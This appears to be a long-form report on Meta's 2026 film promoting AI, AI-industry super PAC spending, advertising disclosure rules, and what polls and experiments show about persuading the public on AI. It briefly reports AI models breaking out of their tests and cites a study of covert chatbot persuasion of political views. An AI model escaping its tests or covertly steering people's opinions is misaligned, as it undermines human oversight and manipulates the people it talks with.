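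ArcaMax reported that both networks did the same elsewhere. In Texas, an advertisement from Leading the Future's network praised the congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "stalwart" Trump conservative and did not mention AI directly, according to KION. The campaigners apparently did not think AI regulation would win votes. Like these advertisements, Meta's film promotes a position on AI by showing people something else.

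Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then promised to pursue the same regulation of AI. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent the most at that stage on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whom it supported with $5.2 million. She lost, as did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a rival of Leading the Future, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign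 against regulation.

Anthropic gave money to Public First's non-profit on the condition that nobody use it on elections, Sledge reports. The gifts may still help the network's election work, because they can free up other money. For example, a group with $10 million for research and $10 million for advertising can move its research budget into advertising if a donor gives it another $10 million for research only. Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

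### Meta's committees and the issue campaigns

Meta has put its political money mainly into state politics. States matter to Meta because they have passed most of America's AI laws. The June tracker lists $45 million for American Tech Excellence and $20 million for META California, neither of which had spent on races yet. Two smaller committees, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, were already active. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that more than $20 million from AI companies had gone to state races, mostly from Meta and Google. The figure comes from the Tech Oversight Project, which is critical of both companies and had collected more than 175 advertisements by AI-funded groups.

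Zuckerberg's public campaign and these committees support each other. In the essay, he warns against slowing down American AI companies, and the committees help elect people who might agree. But viewers would not learn from the film that Meta was also paying to influence state legislative elections.

Some groups advertise about policy without asking for votes. One is Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, which campaigns against stricter regulation. According to Common Dreams, it has opposed state rules and urged Congress to adopt a White House framework from March that would override them. It presents this as a popular cause, but it does not have to disclose its funders, and outsiders cannot tell how many of its supporters are members of the public.

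The Future of Life Institute, whose Anthony Aguirre criticised Zuckerberg's essay, wants much stronger measures than Public First does. In 2023 it organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. As an American charity, it may pay for advertisements about the dangers of AI, but it may not support or oppose candidates. Election-spending totals therefore exclude any money it spends on persuading the public.

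### What advertisers have to disclose

American advertising rules depend on the advertiser's purpose. A company selling a product or improving its image must not deceive people, and it needs evidence for its factual claims. If Meta said that its AI had reduced loneliness by 20%, a regulator could ask for the study, but no study could confirm or refute a line such as "we like those odds". Viewers must be able to tell who paid for a commercial, which is easy when it prominently shows the company's products. The company doesn't have to publish what the commercial cost.

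A super PAC has to disclose far more. Its advertisements for or against a federal candidate must name the committee that paid and state that no candidate authorised them. The committee must also identify donors who give more than $200 in a year, and report large advertising purchases within a day or two when an election is near. Because of these rules, Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that it took in $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, and that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave half of it on 11 February.

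Viewers see much less than this. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the groups use generic names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. Someone who sees one of these names at the end of a commercial has to search the filings to find a connection to AI. California requires many political committees to name their biggest donors in the advertisement itself, which is more useful to television viewers.

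Issue advertising falls in between. Non-profits such as Build American AI and Public First Action can pay for it without publicly naming their donors. Television stations must keep a public record of who bought advertisements on national political issues and how much they paid, but federal law doesn't require this of streaming services or social media. Stricter reporting rules apply to broadcast commercials that name a federal candidate shortly before an election, even without an appeal for votes.

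Disclosure rules for super PACs may still leave some spending hidden. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny. A super PAC's filings identify an advertising firm it pays directly, but if it pays a new company that then hires others, the public may see only the first payment. A watchdog group alleges that this arrangement breaks the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

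## Whether advertising of this kind changes opinions

There appear to be no reliable public figures for what Meta spent on the film, how many people saw it or how it performed in tests. Evidence on whether it changed minds has to come from opinion polls and experiments with other advertisements.

A view count would be limited evidence of whether the campaign changed opinions. If a platform counts a view after a few seconds of automatic play, 100 million views could come from 20 million people who each scrolled past the opening shots five times. Advertisers can also pay a research firm to show a film to a panel and record what people felt and remembered, or to ask a new sample every week what they think of the company. Meta may have results of both kinds, but people can enjoy a minute of dancing and snowboarding without changing their minds about AI.

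Reviews by advertising professionals and online comments cannot show whether the film changed the opinions of its audience. People usually comment because they feel strongly, so someone the film mildly reassured has little reason to write anything.

### Opinion before and after July 2026

Most Americans share the pessimism about jobs that the film's narrator rejects. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. Opinion about AI and relationships is less one-sided. In an earlier Pew survey, 6% of adults said chatbots helped their relationships, 7% said they hurt them, and 35% said neither. Almost all the rest did not use chatbots.

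That earlier survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), ran from 17 to 23 February and asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Press reports often cite its findings that 16% expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one. Another 31% expected equally good and bad effects, and 13% were not sure. People were less gloomy about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

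Several polls published after the film were conducted before it, so a reader who went by publication dates could easily mistake their results for evidence that Meta's campaign had backfired. Pew published McClain and Park's article on 18 August but had interviewed people in the last full week of June. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported the result six days after the film's release, but Gallup had asked the question in May. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, but its interviews ended on 19 July, four days before the film.

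The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University in Connecticut, which asked the same question before and after the campaign's launch. The results are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), which also gives the previous year's result, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026). The table shows the percentage of adults who thought AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives.

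| Date of poll | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44 | 38 | 18 |
| March 2026 | 55 | 34 | 11 |
| September 2026 | 53 | 34 | 13 |

Quinnipiac called the September result "little changed". The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If September's was similar, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is about 4.7 points, so the two-point fall is consistent with a real improvement, no change or a slight worsening.

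Comparing pollsters with one another is harder. In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the main results. YouGov asked a similar question in May (*Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast*, 2026), and Pew asked one in February.

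| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Polls put worry about AI seven points lower in September than in May and one point higher than in February, but neither comparison is a sound way to judge Meta's campaign because the polls used different methods. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and excluding the people who chose it raises Pew's figure from 63% to 75%. YouGov samples people who have signed up to take surveys, whereas Pew and AP-NORC recruit at random.

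*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random recruitment. Only 9% of people gave the positive answer in both Pew's June survey and Gallup's, which offered a middle option, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's, which did not. The questions differ in other ways too, but the middle option probably accounts for much of this 25-point gap. The gap is far larger than any effect one could reasonably expect from a commercial.

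Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In the latest, an Ipsos poll taken from 9 to 13 October, eleven weeks after the film appeared, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Meta's campaign did not make Americans enthusiastic about AI, but it may have made them slightly less hostile than they would have been without it.

### Why polls cannot isolate one campaign

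Much happened between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. Meta laid off about 8,000 people, AI models broke out of their tests, and Anthropic's film aired during the World Cup. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also noted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres had become prominent in major election races.

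The September warnings coincided with signs of growing worry. YouGov polled Americans between 18 and 21 September for *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain too, after a week of warnings about AI. Quinnipiac's steady result from the same month is consistent with this, because people can become more afraid of what AI might do in future without changing their view of how it affects their daily lives.

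If half of American adults saw Meta's film and it reduced the share of worried people among them by two percentage points, the national share would fall by one point. If the September warnings also raised the national share by three points, a poll would show a rise of two, and the campaign would look like a failure even though it had reduced worry. Good news about a medical discovery could also make an ineffective campaign look effective.

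Asking people whether they remember the film does not show whether it changed their opinions, because those who spend hours a day on Facebook are more likely to have seen it and may have liked Meta more to begin with.

Longer trends are a little more informative. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed between 50% and 52% every year since 2023, while AI companies bought Super Bowl commercials and much other advertising. If this advertising had a large and lasting effect, something else must have roughly offset it.

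Overall concern about AI held steady between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. A campaign could therefore succeed with one age group and fail with another without changing the overall figure. Meta's nostalgia for early Facebook might appeal more to people who remember it than to adults under 30, whose concern is growing.

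### Meta's reputation

Meta also has to persuade people who may not trust it. Tech Brew reported that Meta ranked 96th of 100 in a poll it did not name, four spots above Spirit Airlines. The poll is almost certainly the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey by the news site Axios and the polling firm Harris, because Spirit came last in the ranking described in Sherwood News' *Which companies have the best and worst reputations according to Americans*. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) came out on 19 May.

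Meta ranked 96th of the 100 companies in the Harris survey, but American companies with worse reputations may have been left out because few people think about them. According to Axios (2026), Harris first asked 6,226 people to name the companies with the best and worst reputations, and listed the 100 mentioned most. Another 18,523 people then rated companies they knew on qualities such as trust and character.

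Harris collected those ratings between 13 February and 3 March, months before the film and before Meta announced its layoffs. The rank is a baseline for the campaign and does not measure its effect. Meta's reputation was already improving. Day, in *Weekly Data*, lists its gain of 4.1 points among the year's largest, though Meta had started so low that it remained near the bottom.

Anthropic came 15th in the same ranking, Axios (2026) reported, so a company can work in AI without having a poor reputation. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the AI industry's leaders, including 45% who had none. "The industry needs to give people a reason to welcome AI," said Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac.

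### How distrust weakens a message

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, a 1951 paper by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, reports an experiment on whether trust in a source affects persuasion. They gave American students articles on subjects such as whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. They attributed the same article to a source the students trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to one they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The share of students who moved towards the article's view, minus the share who moved away from it, was 23% when they trusted the source and about 7% when they did not.

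Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Some students had apparently remembered the argument but forgotten its source, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín combined many later experiments and found that the effect appears mainly when people learn the source of a message after taking it in. Meta is less likely to benefit from the effect because viewers see the company's apps throughout its film, and the script offers little argument to remember apart from the company's own record.

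A distrusted company can damage its image by advertising its good intentions. In a 2006 article, Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz tested how people judge good works by companies with bad reputations. The good works improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, had no effect when people were unsure, and hurt its image when the motives seemed insincere. Companies also did badly if they appeared to spend more on advertising a good deed than on the deed itself. By that standard, Meta might do better with a commercial about its billion-dollar fund for towns, once the towns have received some of the money.

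### What experiments with advertisements have found

The most thorough evidence on short persuasive films comes from politics. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments during the 2016 American presidential election and published them in 2020 as *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*. They randomly assigned about 34,000 people to watch real campaign advertisements or a car insurance commercial, then asked the viewers what they thought of the candidates.

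A political advertisement moved the average rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, as if five viewers in every 100 had changed their rating by one point and the other 95 had kept theirs. The effect on how people intended to vote was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and the effects varied little with who paid for the advertisement or which party the viewer supported.

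Meta's film could do better than this, because Americans had firm opinions about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump and may be less certain about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 53% of adults said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. But most of them know Meta well, so the film may shift views of AI more easily than views of the company.

Small effects can still be worth paying for. During the Covid-19 pandemic, public-health organisations ran 819 randomised experiments with vaccine advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. On average, the advertisements shifted survey answers by about 1% of their starting level, at a cost of roughly $3.41 for each person influenced. At that price, changing the minds of one in every 100 American adults would cost about $9 million, a small fraction of the $3.4 billion Meta spent on marketing and sales in a single quarter. However, worry about AI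 may be harder to change, and the health organisations were more trusted than Meta.

There is less evidence about messages on AI itself. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. If the effect of reassurance is equally specific, a film about friendship might calm fears about loneliness without reducing fears about unemployment.

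Advertising effects also fade, so a company that wants lasting goodwill may have to keep advertising. In 2006, the Texas governor Rick Perry let Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw choose at random when his television commercials would start in different parts of the state. They reported in *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that support for Perry rose strongly where the commercials were running, but that most of the gain was gone a week later.

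Conversation can be far more persuasive than a film. In *Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views* (2026), Yamil Velez, Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla had 3,160 people use chatbots. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by the equivalent of 21 percentage points. A chatbot can ask why somebody disagrees and answer that objection, whereas Meta's narrator gives every viewer the same speech. But eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot moved opinion by only one point.

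### A test that would answer the question

A researcher could recruit Americans who had not seen the film and ask them about several companies and technologies, to hide the study's purpose. A week later, the researcher would randomly assign each person to watch either Meta's film or an unrelated commercial, then ask the questions again. Random assignment would make the groups similar in other ways, including how much of the news they had read, so any reliable difference in their later answers would come from the film.

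A third group could watch a version without the logos and the lines about Meta's history. If that version reassured people more than the original, Meta's name probably weakened the message. The comparison would be imperfect because the cuts would also remove most of the script's argument.

The questions should measure trust in Meta separately from worry about AI, and should distinguish worries about connection, jobs and loss of control. Meta's spokesperson said the campaign was a response to "AI doomers", so a film that improved Meta's image without changing anyone's expectations of AI would have missed its stated purpose. The researcher could also ask whether people would accept an AI data centre in their own community, which is closer to Meta's business. Americans opposed this by 65% to 24% in March, and a change in that opinion would matter more to Meta than greater optimism about the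 future.

The study would have to be large. The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a given fall from the 53% who told Quinnipiac that AI would do them more harm than good.

| Fall caused by the film | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,300 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |

The study would need fewer people if the researcher used each person's earlier answers to measure change, instead of only comparing the two groups. However, it would have to start with extra people to allow for dropouts. The researcher should survey everyone again about four weeks later, and if 30% had stopped responding by then, each group would have to start with more than 6,000 people to detect a three-point effect.

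An experiment like this would show how the film affects people who watch all of it, but at home many viewers look away or skip it. Meta could measure the effect under normal conditions with tools it already offers advertisers, which randomly withhold an advertisement from some users and survey both groups. It could use them for its next film and let independent academics control the analysis and publish the result whatever it was, as it did in the 2020 study of people who left Facebook and Instagram.
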